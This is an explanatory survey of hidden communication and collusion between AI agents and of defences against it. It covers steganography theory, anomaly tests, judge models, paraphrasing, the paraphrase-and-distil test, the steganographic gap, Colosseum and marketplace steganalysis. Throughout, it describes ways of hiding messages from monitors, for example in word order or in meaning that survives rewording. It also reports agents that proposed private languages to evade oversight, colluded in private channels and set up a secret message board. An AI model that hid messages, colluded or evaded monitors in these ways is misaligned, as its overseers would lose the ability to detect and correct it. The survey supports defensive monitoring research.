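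Agents might sometimes agree on a code without communicating. In tests from 2024, two copies of GPT-4 independently chose the same simple code about 56% of the time and the same complex one about 16% of the time. Those figures are old, and Motwani and colleagues found that such skills improved as models did. Some schemes also replace the shared secret with public keys, which the parties can exchange openly. These schemes protect the message only against monitors with limited computing power, which includes every real monitor.

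Another assumption is that everyone knows exactly how likely each innocent text is. Scientific American notes that people's writing is too unpredictable for perfect security, whereas AI generates text by better-defined rules. The theorem therefore fits AI agents better than it fits Simmons's prisoners. Still, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues count this assumption among the main limitations of their work, because normal content changes over time and depends on its context. If an agent imitates the wrong distribution, for instance because an honest agent would have had different instructions, *D* is no longer zero. But the monitor has the same uncertainty about what is normal, so it may be unable to exploit the mistake.

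Finally, the theorem assumes that the monitor only reads the text, but real monitors may have other evidence. The University of Oxford's announcement of the result included a warning that someone could still find the steganography app on a user's phone. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a tool call that runs an encoding program, or an unexplained key in its files.

The receiver's later behaviour may also expose the agents, because a secret is of little use to an agent that never acts on it. If two rival bidding agents exchange only polite remarks but always submit matching bids, an investigator has grounds for suspicion even if the remarks pass every test. The theorem covers only the output text, so a model that works out a hidden message may also leave traces in its activations, though there would be less to find if an outside program did the encoding. Perfect security in the text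 doesn't rule out any of these methods, but the theorem doesn't show that they work.

### When the monitor knows what honest messages look like

Even a monitor with very good information can fail to detect a hidden message. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) ask what such a monitor can conclude when an agent's messages look exactly as they should. They describe a personal assistant that runs on a user's device, can read private health records and hands routine tasks to another agent in the cloud. The monitor sees every message that leaves the device. It knows how an honest assistant writes, how common each kind of private record is and which forms of cheating to suspect. But it doesn't know which record lay behind a given message, because telling the monitor would disclose the record.

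Pandey and colleagues prove that this one gap can be enough to hide a leak. In their simplest case, a sender tells a receiver which of 16 routes an incident should take and adds one binary digit that the task doesn't require. An honest sender picks the digit at random, while a leaking sender uses it to reveal a private fact that is true in half of all cases. The messages, the receiver's actions and the success rate are statistically identical for both senders, although the honest one reveals 4 bits about the private record and the leaking one reveals 5. Someone who knew the private fact could compare it with the digit and would have a 75% chance of correctly guessing which sender wrote a single message. With more messages, the guess would soon be almost certain to be right.

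The researchers then ran an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. It read one of 64 invented incident records and wrote a three-line message, from which a simple program picked a route. The records also contained administrative details that the model was instructed not to disclose. The researchers built two senders that leaked one bit of these details. The cruder sender used the bit to decide which of the model's ordinary messages to favour, which slightly changed how often different messages appeared. The more careful sender kept those frequencies almost the same.

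| Result | Cruder sender | More careful sender |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver recovered the private bit | 100% | 97.7% |
| Incidents routed correctly (honest sender: 98.90%) | 98.60% | 98.95% |
| AUROC of general-purpose monitors, one message | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |
| AUROC of the informed monitor, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| AUROC of the informed monitor, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| AUROC of a monitor that knew the bit and the code, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

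The general-purpose monitors examined the messages' format, characters and how unexpected the wording was. They did no better than guessing even against the cruder sender, which leaked its bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The informed monitor knew the cruder sender's rule and looked for the changes it caused. The researchers' estimate of those changes implies a divergence of at least 0.07 nats per message, about seven times that of the agent that writes "Done" too often. This helps explain why 16 messages revealed so much more than one.

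Even so, the informed monitor's AUROC of 0.972 makes it look better than it was. At the threshold the researchers had set in advance, it caught 36 of 64 groups of messages from the cruder sender and wrongly flagged 1 of 64 honest groups. The researchers had also given it more information than a real monitor would have, including the honest model's exact probabilities for each of the 64 records.

The informed monitor depended on a flaw in the honest sender, which stated at least one of the forbidden details in 18.8% of its messages. Honest messages therefore already varied with the private bit, so favouring some of them changed the overall frequencies. Pandey and colleagues prove that, when the two values of the bit are equally common and the code is balanced between them, the change is proportional to how strongly honest messages depend on the bit. If honest messages don't depend on it at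 all, the changes for the two values cancel out, leaving the monitor nothing to detect. Making honest agents more discreet protects privacy in ordinary use, but it also makes this kind of leak harder to detect.

Only the monitor that knew the private bit and the code succeeded against the more careful sender. A sender that shares a fresh secret key with the receiver could, in theory, defeat that monitor too. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) also designed covert conversations that no monitor with limited computing power can tell from honest ones, given standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions. According to Pandey and colleagues, this holds even if the monitor knows the agents' private information.

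The experiment used one small model on one artificial task, and the researchers added the more careful sender after the main experiment. Each round also used a new private bit. Repeatedly sending a fact that stays the same, such as a diagnosis, is riskier because a monitor that knows the code would detect the repetition within a few rounds. The proofs do not depend on the choice of model, so using a more capable model would not remove the monitor's disadvantage.

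Pandey and colleagues got much better results by replacing each message with one of 16 standard phrases, one for each route, or with "REJECT" if the message named no valid route. The receiver made the same decision as before in all 57,344 comparisons, but its accuracy at reading the private bit fell from 100% to 49.95%, which is no better than chance.

This protection doesn't require anyone to recognise a hidden message, and it works even if the sender and receiver share a key. Each incident has only one correct route, so the sender can leak information only by getting the route wrong. For a private bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, the leak is at most twice the routing-error rate, or about 0.028 bits per message in the experiment. Over a thousand messages, that could total up to 28 bits. The method also works only where a short list of standard messages is enough, so it cannot protect agents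 that need to write to each other freely.

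## How well do reading and rewording messages work in practice?

A short list of standard phrases is enough only for agents that have little to tell each other. If agents must write freely, the operator can check their messages for anything suspicious or have another model reword each message before delivery. Both defences are simple and need only the text, so an operator that rents a closed model can use them too.

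### Looking for unusual wording

An anomaly test starts with messages that the operator believes to be honest. Software measures patterns in them, such as how often certain words occur or how predictable each word is, and then scores new messages by how much they differ. The operator doesn't need to know the agents' secret code, but the test catches only codes that change the patterns it measures. Tests of this kind did no better than guessing at detecting the leaking senders that Pandey and colleagues built.

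Even the first step, collecting honest samples, is difficult for models' written reasoning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this step is circular, because the operator must already be able to tell which samples contain hidden messages. Samples from one model may also be a poor guide to another, because normal reasoning varies with the model and its training.

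The test can miss a hidden message that looks ordinary, or flag strange text that is a harmless by-product of training. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a very oddly worded passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and consider it unclear whether the passage is a code or a quirk.

### Asking a language model to judge

The operator can instead ask a language model to read a conversation and rate how suspicious it is. The model can detect patterns that word statistics miss, such as two bidding agents repeatedly discussing the weather for no reason. But its ratings depend on an unstated standard of what is normal, and it cannot detect a perfectly secure hidden message or an attempt to collude that leaves no trace in the messages.

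In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested a judge against hidden messages they had planted in a model's answers. The judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers penalised any answer that scored above 0.5. This penalty ruled out their most blatant scheme, which hid a lot of information but produced odd-looking answers. After they adapted the scheme to take the judge into account, it still got an average of 2 bits of hidden information per answer past both the judge and a paraphraser, with only a small loss of quality.

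A current model would be a better judge than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but current agents would also be better at hiding things. Even with newer models, a judge's performance against agents that ignore it is a poor guide to its performance against agents that expect to be checked. The agents in the Hugging Face incident expected someone to check their transcripts.

### The regulator experiment

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that could block messages. One agent, the encoder, had to convey a secret number to another, the decoder. The judge, a third agent called the regulator, read each message first and blocked any that seemed to contain numerical information. The decoder then told the encoder whether it had worked out the number, so that the encoder could try something else. The encoder and decoder had ten rounds and had not agreed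 on a code in advance. All three agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

The decoder did not find the number in any of ten runs. The regulator blocked some of the encoder's messages because they were too explicit. Others passed the regulator but were too vague for the decoder to understand. Since the encoder never invented a workable code, these results don't show whether the regulator would have recognised one.

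Huang and colleagues conclude that the risk is much lower when agents have no prior agreement and face strict monitoring. Their experiment can't separate the effects of these two conditions, because every run had a regulator and no run gave the agents a shared code. Ten failures are also compatible with a fairly high risk. If the agents had a 26% chance of success in each run, all ten runs would still fail about one time in twenty.

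The regulator's task was easier than a real monitor's because the secret was known to be a number. The experiment also had no honest agents, so it couldn't measure a false-alarm rate. Agents can sometimes pass hidden messages without a prior agreement, as the two copies of GPT-4 did in the 2024 tests.

### Private vocabulary

Messages can be hard to read even when the agents aren't hiding anything. In September 2026, the AI company Emergence published a report on the language of agents that had shared a simulated world. The company had built the simulation to study agents over weeks, because most tests last only minutes or hours (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*).

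In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026) describes an experiment with eight worlds, each with a small population of agents. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. One agent would introduce a phrase, others would adopt it, and soon they were all using it without explanation. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) gives several examples.

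| Expression | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|
| cold hands | an independent reviewer |
| the ledger remembers | your past behaviour will count against you |
| forge-smith | an agent that makes tools for other agents |
| name-first | taking responsibility by putting your name to a statement |

The phrase "The ledger remembers" appeared more than 5,000 times. One agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which seems to mean a document that improved with each of three reviews.

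In some worlds of Emergence's 16-day experiment, up to half of the messages were indecipherable, according to *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026). Baronchelli writes that the agents have not been shown to hide their conversations deliberately or to have invented an entirely new language, though the article's title implies both. Emergence ran each world only once, so it is unclear how reliably such slang develops.

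Slang can spread without anyone planning it. In an experiment by Baronchelli and Damon Centola, pairs of people were shown the same face and rewarded if they gave it the same name. They saw their partner's choice but not the rest of the group's. When anyone could be paired with anyone else, the group eventually settled on one name. Agents that keep meeting and remember earlier exchanges are in a similar position, and a shared phrase saves them from explaining everything again.

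Messages can also become unreadable when they are made more efficient. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, researchers had agents invent compact notations and kept the ones that gave correct answers with less text. A human reader might be unable to follow these notations, even though they were meant only to save computing.

Slang looks strange to an outsider, unlike a steganographic message, so a monitor can tell that there is a meaning to work out. It can often work out what a phrase means by reading the first messages that used it. Even a very capable monitor lacks this context if it reads each message in isolation.

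Some agents propose languages to avoid being watched. *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Beltoft, Brach and colleagues, 2026) searched posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and classified 518 that proposed new languages. The stated aim was to use less text in 166 of them and to evade oversight in 59. The researchers could not establish how spontaneous these proposals were, since a person may have prompted an agent to post them. Other language models could learn all the languages from their descriptions alone, so a monitor that finds a description may be able to learn the language too.

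Private vocabulary still causes practical problems. A monitor that flagged every message it could not decipher would have flagged up to half of the traffic in some of Emergence's worlds, despite no evidence of concealment. Real codes could easily go unnoticed among so many false alarms. Slang can also help agents organise something harmful. Baronchelli notes that words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" acquired practical force on the message board in the Hugging Face incident. Individual models also invent jargon. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic on its appearance in the reasoning of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during training.

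### What rewording removes

Paraphrasing can remove a hidden message that nobody has noticed. Suppose a warehouse agent writes "the delivery is late" to mean yes and "the delivery is delayed" to mean no. A paraphraser rewrites the sentence in its own words. If its choice of words doesn't depend on which version it read, any given rewording is as likely after a yes as after a no, so the receiver learns nothing about which one the agent meant.

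A real paraphraser may tend to reuse the words it has just read. Suppose it writes "late" 60% of the time after reading "late", but only 40% of the time after reading "delayed". Each report then carries about 0.03 bits of hidden information instead of 1, but this adds up over many reports. If the agent gave the same hidden answer in 100 reports, a receiver who went by the more common word would be right about 98% of the time.

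Paraphrasing is much less effective against information hidden in the order of a message's items, because a faithful paraphraser rewords each item but keeps their order. An agent that lists three late deliveries can put them in 6 orders, which is enough to hide 2.6 bits. Ten deliveries have about 3.6 million orders, enough for almost 22 bits. The operator could have the paraphraser sort every list alphabetically, except for lists of instructions that the receiver must follow in order.

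Hidden information is even harder to remove when it is carried by a message's meaning, such as an agent's choice among eight equally good restaurants. The more accurately a paraphraser preserves what an honest agent wants to convey, the more accurately it also preserves a code that uses the same content.

### How much gets through

Roger and Greenblatt made an early measurement of how well rewording removes hidden messages. They mainly worried that a model might hide its own reasoning from human readers, but they noted that copies of a model could use the same techniques to communicate. They built six ways of hiding random messages in answers to 256 general requests and 254 maths problems. In most tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded them. The rewording model had to be the weaker one because a model that could read the code might also preserve it.

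They estimated the surviving information from how often the receiver recovered the whole message. If a message has *n* bits and the receiver recovers it with frequency *f*, the estimate is

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)].

For a four-bit message, the formula gives 4 bits if the receiver always succeeds and 0 if it succeeds one time in sixteen, as it would by guessing. If it succeeds half the time, the estimate is only about 1 bit, because the receiver doesn't know which half of its readings are correct. The formula assumes that a message arrives either intact or completely scrambled, so it underestimates how much information gets through when part of a message survives.

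Several schemes could hide multiple bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, an agent would have to write about a megabyte to pass on 375 characters of plain text. Paraphrasing therefore severely limits an agent's ability to send documents, but not its ability to send a prearranged signal.

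A paraphraser that usually spots a hidden message can still let a surprising amount through. Roger and Greenblatt consider an *n*-bit message that the paraphraser and the colluding receiver each spot a fraction *q* of the time, independently. About *nq*(1 − *q*) bits get through per answer on average, because the paraphraser sometimes misses a whole message that the receiver then reads. With a 30-bit message and *q* = 0.9, that is 2.7 bits per answer.

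Researchers designed the codes used in these tests, but models may also develop codes during training. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Mathew and others in which steganography arose more organically, as models trained against an overseer. Mathew and others reported that such messages could survive paraphrasing.

Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, tested directly whether messages carried by meaning survive rewording. They hid short messages, averaging about 4 to 6 bits each, in the reasoning of four open models. One version encoded the message in the wording, and the other in the way the model reasoned, whatever words it used. A paraphraser then reworded the reasoning without changing its content. The table gives the share of messages that the receiver still recovered exactly.

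| Model | Maths, hidden in wording | Maths, hidden in reasoning | Science, hidden in wording | Science, hidden in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 54% | 90% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78% | 86% | 85% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12% | 30% | 82% | 92% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43% | 66% | 76% | 89% |

Messages in the reasoning survived more often in every case, as expected, but messages in the wording also survived surprisingly often. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, Roger and Greenblatt's formula gives roughly 3.5 bits per answer, compared with less than 2 in most of their own tests. The two studies used different codes, texts and paraphrasers, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

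The choice of paraphraser matters. In the main tests, each model paraphrased its own reasoning. When Zhou and May used MiMo-V2.5-Pro instead, recovery on the maths problems rose by 29 percentage points for Qwen's messages and fell by 38 for DeepSeek's. An operator can't assume that a paraphraser that works on one model's messages will work on another's. When the researchers told the paraphraser which feature of the reasoning carried the message, recovery on the science questions fell by 58 to 72 points in the three models they tested.

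### The paraphrase-and-distil test

Rewording can also serve as a test for hidden content. If a model's reasoning contains a code that helps it solve problems, rewording the reasoning should make it less useful. Anthropic used a version of this test in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6:

1. Collect the model's written reasoning on a set of problems.
2. Have another model reword it.
3. Train one copy of a model on the original reasoning and another copy on the reworded version.
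4. Compare the two copies' scores on new problems.

The third step is called distillation, because it transfers one model's skill to another through examples. It makes the comparison fairer than giving the model a reworded version of its own reasoning would, because the unfamiliar style alone might make the model perform worse. If the original wording contained useful hidden information, only the first copy could learn to use it, so that copy should score higher.

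Hidden information can make a large difference to performance. Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to hide one step of its reasoning in an innocent-looking introduction. Its answers then matched the user's political views 80% of the time, compared with 54% without any intermediate reasoning. A gap of that size would be easy to see in a comparison of scores.

The test has advantages over reading the text. It needs no collection of honest samples, and according to Anwar and colleagues it can detect even perfectly secure steganography, because it measures what the text enables a model to do. They object that it can't detect a code that survives paraphrasing, because both copies would learn from the same hidden information and score equally well. In Zhou and May's science tests, the receiver recovered up to 99% of messages after rewording, so such a code might produce almost no gap between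 the two scores.

Equal scores with the original and paraphrased reasoning can mean that there was no hidden code, or that the paraphraser failed to remove it. A difference in scores is also ambiguous, because the paraphraser may have dropped a useful detail from honest reasoning. Evaluators could reduce this uncertainty by planting several kinds of known code and measuring how much of each the paraphraser removes.

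The test is also limited for groups of agents because it can detect only hidden information that improves scores on the chosen problems. It would miss a signal that tells another agent when to begin a forbidden plan, because the signal would not help either copy solve the maths problems.

### What rewording costs

Rewording can also make honest agents' messages worse. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, it lowered the measured quality of answers to general requests by 8% but had little effect on the maths answers. Zhou and May found that models could work out the final answer almost as accurately from reworded reasoning as from the original, with a difference of about 1%. Rewording therefore seems to do little harm when a message explains a solution, and more when the exact wording matters.

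Small losses may accumulate as a message passes through several agents. Huang and colleagues had one agent interpret a technical report, a second turn the interpretation into an advertisement and a third polish the result. Another model scored how far the advertisement had drifted from the report, from 1 for full accuracy to 10 for fabrication. Average scores for five products ranged from 5.7 to 7.3. Omissions were the most common error (32 of 61), and a paraphraser could also omit a safety condition that looks like a minor detail. Still, a careful paraphraser should do better than these agents did, because advertising encourages exaggeration.

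Code and numbers are harder to paraphrase. The order in which a program calls two functions may be essential, or it may be arbitrary and could hide a bit of information. The paraphraser may need to understand the whole program to tell which. If it swaps calls whose order matters, the program breaks, but if it leaves the order alone, any hidden information survives. It also can't change a measurement without making it false. Roger and Greenblatt suggest coding standards that leave fewer arbitrary choices, and penalties for text that is hard to paraphrase. These would give agents less room to hide messages, but also less freedom to use unusual solutions when a problem calls for them.

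At 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo reword GPT-4's answers added about 5% to the cost but about 50% to the time, because the smaller model was only twice as fast and could not start until the larger one had finished. Agents that work in sequence would face this delay at every handover. A stronger paraphraser might preserve the meaning better, but it would cost more and might be able to read the hidden code it is supposed to remove.

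## Can hidden communication be detected from its effects on behaviour?

A secret message is useful only if it changes what its receiver does. A monitor may therefore be able to detect hidden communication by studying the receiver's behaviour, even if the message looks ordinary and nobody can decode it. For example, a warden who notices that a prisoner starts digging whenever a certain kind of letter arrives knows enough to act without decoding the letters.

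A monitor can look for the effects of hidden communication in experiments, by rerunning the receiver with a different message, or in records of what the agents did. Experiments give clearer evidence, but they require control over the agents.

### Swapping the message

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) sets out an experiment for agents that pass each other internal numbers instead of text. The tester reruns the receiver with the same model, instructions and settings but a different message, such as one from an unrelated case. In an invented example, a receiver answers 80% of questions correctly with the right message, 60% with an unrelated one and 50% with none. Receiving any message raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, perhaps because it makes the receiver work more carefully, and the content of the right message adds another 20.

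*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a finer test for models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. The researchers change one fact in what the sender passes on and check whether the receiver's answer changes to match.

Swapping a message shows whether it changes the reader's behaviour, but honest messages can do that too. An agent that reads "the meeting has moved to three o'clock" will change its plans, even though nothing is hidden in the message. To detect a hidden message, the monitor also needs to know how much the same text would help a reader who doesn't know the code.

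### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure, the steganographic gap. An auditor gives the same message to its intended receiver and to a trusted outside reader, the Sentinel, which should be about as capable as the receiver but doesn't know the code. Both then attempt a test task. The definition uses these symbols:

- *Z* is the message.
- *X* is everything else the two readers see during the test, such as the question and the instructions.
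- *Y* is the correct answer.
- *u* is the scoring rule, for example one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one.
- *V*ᵣ and *V*ₛ are the sets of strategies available to the receiver and the Sentinel. A strategy *d* turns what a reader sees into an answer.
- *U*ᵣ and *U*ₛ are the highest average scores that the two readers can reach with those strategies.

For the receiver, the best average scores without and with the message are

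*U*ᵣ(*Y* | *X*) = sup E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*))] and *U*ᵣ(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) = sup E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*, *Z*))],

where E is the average over test cases and sup is the highest value that any strategy *d* in *V*ᵣ can approach. The message's usefulness to the receiver is the difference, *I*ᵣ = *U*ᵣ(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − *U*ᵣ(*Y* | *X*). Its usefulness to the Sentinel, *I*ₛ, has the same form. The steganographic gap is

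Δ = *I*ᵣ − *I*ₛ.

Suppose one agent sends another a polite status report, and the auditor asks which of two sealed bids is lower. Without the report, the receiver and the Sentinel both guess and are right 50% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 80% of the time and the Sentinel 55%. The report therefore raises the receiver's accuracy by 30 points and the Sentinel's by 5, a gap of 25 points. Anwar and colleagues also normalise the gap, dividing it by the receiver's gain, *I*ᵣ, so that its maximum is 1. Here the result is 25/30, or about 0.83, which means that the Sentinel can't use 83% of the report's useful information.

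Nobody can try every possible strategy, so the researchers estimated the scores by prompting. They usually sampled five passages of reasoning per question, asked each model to answer immediately with and without the passage, and averaged its scores over ten attempts. If a passage made a model's answers worse, they counted its usefulness as zero, because the best strategy would be to ignore it. If prompting fails to bring out the Sentinel's full ability, the gap looks too large and may cause a false alarm, and if it fails to bring out the receiver's, the auditor may miss a code.

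Like the paraphrase-and-distil test, the method doesn't need a collection of honest messages and can detect even perfectly secure steganography. A single useful bit can produce a large gap, but a long hidden message produces no gap if it doesn't help with the test.

### Testing the gap on planted codes

Anwar and colleagues mostly tested the measure on a single model reading its own reasoning, as if it were sending itself messages. They say that extending the measure to separate agents is trivial, but they did not test this.

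In the first test, the researchers scrambled a growing share of the words in a passage with a simple letter-substitution cipher. The Sentinel read the scrambled version and the receiver read the original. When the two were equally capable, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as the scrambled share grew. This shows that the measure responds to a difference in understanding, but the researchers had created that difference themselves.

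A more realistic test used copies of a small model trained to track a coin through a series of flips. One copy reasoned with two code words for heads and tails, another used four, and the third used plain language.

| Receiver's code | Sentinel's code | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | None | 0.92 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |
| Two code words | None | 0.70 |
| None | None | 0.01 |

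The Sentinel lacked two of the receiver's code words in both the second and third rows, but the gaps were very different. A Sentinel that knew half the code could apparently work out much of the rest. Giving a Sentinel more time to reason also shrank the gap, because it worked out the code words' meanings more often.

The researchers then planted six codes in summaries of loan applications: two in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning. The trained receiver made the right decision every time, while the Sentinel was right 48 to 74% of the time, which left gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points. The measure therefore detected all six codes, including the two in the meaning, which had survived both paraphrasers the researchers tried.

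Part of the largest gap arose because the Sentinel had been trained on short summaries and did worse on the longer ones that carried this code. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which cut the gap from 52 points to about 35. A large gap can therefore come from the Sentinel's limited ability rather than a hidden code. Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several Sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists with very capable ones, a hidden code becomes the more likely explanation.

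The result also depends on the test task. The letter cipher leaves numerals unchanged, so the Sentinel could still find the answers to maths problems in scrambled reasoning, and the gap was close to zero. The gap was large when the task was to tell whether the same reasoning mentioned being evaluated. An auditor who had tried only the maths task would have missed the code.

### Colosseum: who gains and who loses?

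The steganographic gap requires a copy of the receiver that the auditor can rerun at will. *Colosseum* instead examines the agents' decisions to test whether some members of a team did well at the others' expense. It covers tasks in which the agents are supposed to maximise a joint score, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings or moving patients and supplies between hospitals.

The basic measure is regret, the score that a choice gave up. Let *F*(*x*) be the team's score for a set of choices *x*, and let *x*\* be the choices the team makes when nobody colludes. A coalition is Δ-collusive if its choices *x*′ lower the score by at least Δ:

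*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*′) ≥ Δ.

(This Δ is unrelated to the steganographic gap.) Each agent also has its own regret, which is the most it could have added to its reward by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus its members' average regret. For example, suppose two colluding agents could have gained 1 and 3 more points, and the four others could have gained 4, 5, 7 and 8. The averages are 2 and 6, so the coalition's advantage is 4 points.

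Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel, without telling them to collude. They compared each model's runs with control runs in which everyone talked in public, and had GPT-5.4 rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

In 11 of the 19 models (58%), the pair gained an advantage over the control runs. The researchers count any gain above zero as collusion in the agents' actions. But if the private channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a gain by luck, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. The average gain was 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect may be zero. The rating of the messages rose by a statistically significant 0.51. The researchers conclude in an appendix that a private channel reliably leads to collusive talk but not to a gain from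 it.

They then ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times instead of 10 and found a significant gain of 2.18 points. But they had picked this model because its first result was high, so the finding needs a fresh test. When they explicitly told the pairs to favour themselves, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage.

The agents' actions often didn't match their words. Some agents planned to collude but then made choices that didn't help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An audit of actions would miss these plans, even though such agents might succeed on a later attempt.

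Collusion can also be invisible in the team's total score. In the hospital task, the researchers told coalitions to benefit themselves without lowering the total. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually managed this, and the team's regret stayed about the same as in honest runs. Finding out who had benefited required comparing the coalition with the rest of the team.

To make that comparison, the auditor has to know the scoring rule and who belongs to the coalition. A team of six contains 57 possible subgroups of two or more. If an auditor tested each at a 1% false-alarm rate and the tests were independent, an honest team would set off at least one alarm 44% of the time. *Colosseum* is therefore more useful for finding out which models and team structures are prone to collusion than for monitoring a team whose coalitions, if any, are unknown. It requires control runs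 but not access to the models' internals. Its tasks involve a single round of decisions, so they have no delayed effects.

### Agents with different owners

On a shared marketplace, no single company can rerun all the agents or read their private instructions. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives the example of a procurement platform where rival suppliers' agents secretly take turns winning contracts. Each bid looks defensible, and the operator sees at most the messages, tool calls and timing.

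*Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) proposed detecting this kind of problem with black-box tests, which use only the agents' visible behaviour. According to Ghanem, the method relies largely on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, across repeated runs. Suppose an agent ends half its messages with "Regards" and half with "Best wishes", and a rival wins half the auctions. If the sign-off matches the result every time, the two share 1 bit of mutual information. If it matches 80% of the time, they share about 0.28 bits, and if it matches only half the time, they share none. The monitor can measure this without knowing what "Regards" means. Ghanem's main criticisms are that Tailor tested the method on agents without tools, and only against variations on a fixed family of codes.

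Ghanem's own method combines five kinds of evidence:

1. mutual information between an agent's output and results such as who won;
2. whether the pattern disappears when the monitor shuffles which agent goes with which result;
3. unusual wording compared with honest messages in the same setting;
4. the timing and frequency of actions;
5. the order and content of tool calls.

For the second, the monitor shuffles the records many times and compares the real figure with the average and standard deviation of the shuffled ones. If the sign-off matches the result in 80 of 100 auctions, and shuffled records match in 50 on average with a standard deviation of 5, the real figure is 6 standard deviations above the average. A small model then combines all five into one suspicion score. Colluding agents would have to make their timing and tool calls look honest as well as their words.

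To set the threshold, the operator runs groups that are not colluding, in the same setting and on the same kind of task as the monitored groups, and scores them in the same way. For a 1% false-alarm limit, the threshold is the score that only 1% of these non-colluding groups exceed. This method requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it needs a lot of data. A 0.1% limit needs about 1,000 non-colluding groups, so 100 are too few to set a meaningful threshold. The limit also holds only if the monitored groups resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

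Ghanem also proves a limit on how well any monitor of this kind can perform. If ε is the divergence between the records that honest and colluding groups leave, recall (the share of colluding groups caught) can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most √(ε/2). With ε = 0.005 nats and a 1% false-alarm rate, no such monitor could catch more than 6% of colluding groups. Under the simplifying assumption that messages are independent, this limit falls to 3.5% for a monitor that sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages.

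Ghanem has not yet measured the method's performance, so how close it comes to this ceiling is unknown. The numbers in the paper's results tables are illustrative placeholders. The planned experiments cover bidding, peer review and code review, with an opponent that keeps changing its code in response to the detector. Ghanem expects difficulty detecting messages spread over several sessions, and suggests linking each agent's records across sessions to recover the pattern.

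### Agents that act alike for innocent reasons

Two agents may behave alike because they run on the same model, learned from the same data or face the same prices. If steel becomes more expensive, honest suppliers' agents will all raise their bids at the same time. A monitor that looks only for coordinated behaviour could mistake this for a cartel.

Even models from different companies can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers later became known. The models tended to be wrong about the same questions and in the same direction, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs as causes. Some of the models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

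The swapping experiment is a good defence against this problem. If two agents agree only because they think alike, replacing the messages between them won't change their behaviour. Monitors that work from records can't run this experiment. Ghanem instead calibrates the threshold on honest groups with the same models and tasks, so that innocent similarity raises it. This prevents false alarms but lowers recall, because colluding groups whose agents look no more alike than those in honest groups will go undetected.

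The honest groups used for comparison also affect how good a monitor looks in tests. Mohsin and Rahman include difficult ones, such as agents that coordinate honestly in private, agents that refuse instructions to collude, and groups whose openly known costs push them towards the same choice as the colluders. A monitor that can distinguish colluders only from agents that barely interact may perform much worse on these groups.

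### What counts as normal?

An operator has to decide how much agreement between agents is normal before measuring how much is suspicious. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with this choice. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and give the same answer 75% of the time. If every question is equally hard, independent models would agree only 68% of the time, so 75% looks suspicious. But if half the questions are easy (99% correct) and half are hard (61% correct), independent models would agree 75% of the time, so the observed rate is normal.

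The supposedly honest groups may be colluding too. Researchers usually treat agents as honest if nobody told them to collude, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident set up a message board without being told to. If OpenAI had used those runs to calibrate a monitor, the agents' secret coordination would have counted as normal behaviour. Ghanem recommends including at least one test in which collusion arises from the agents' rewards rather than from instructions. This would show whether the monitor can detect such collusion, but it wouldn't guarantee that the groups treated as honest are free of it.

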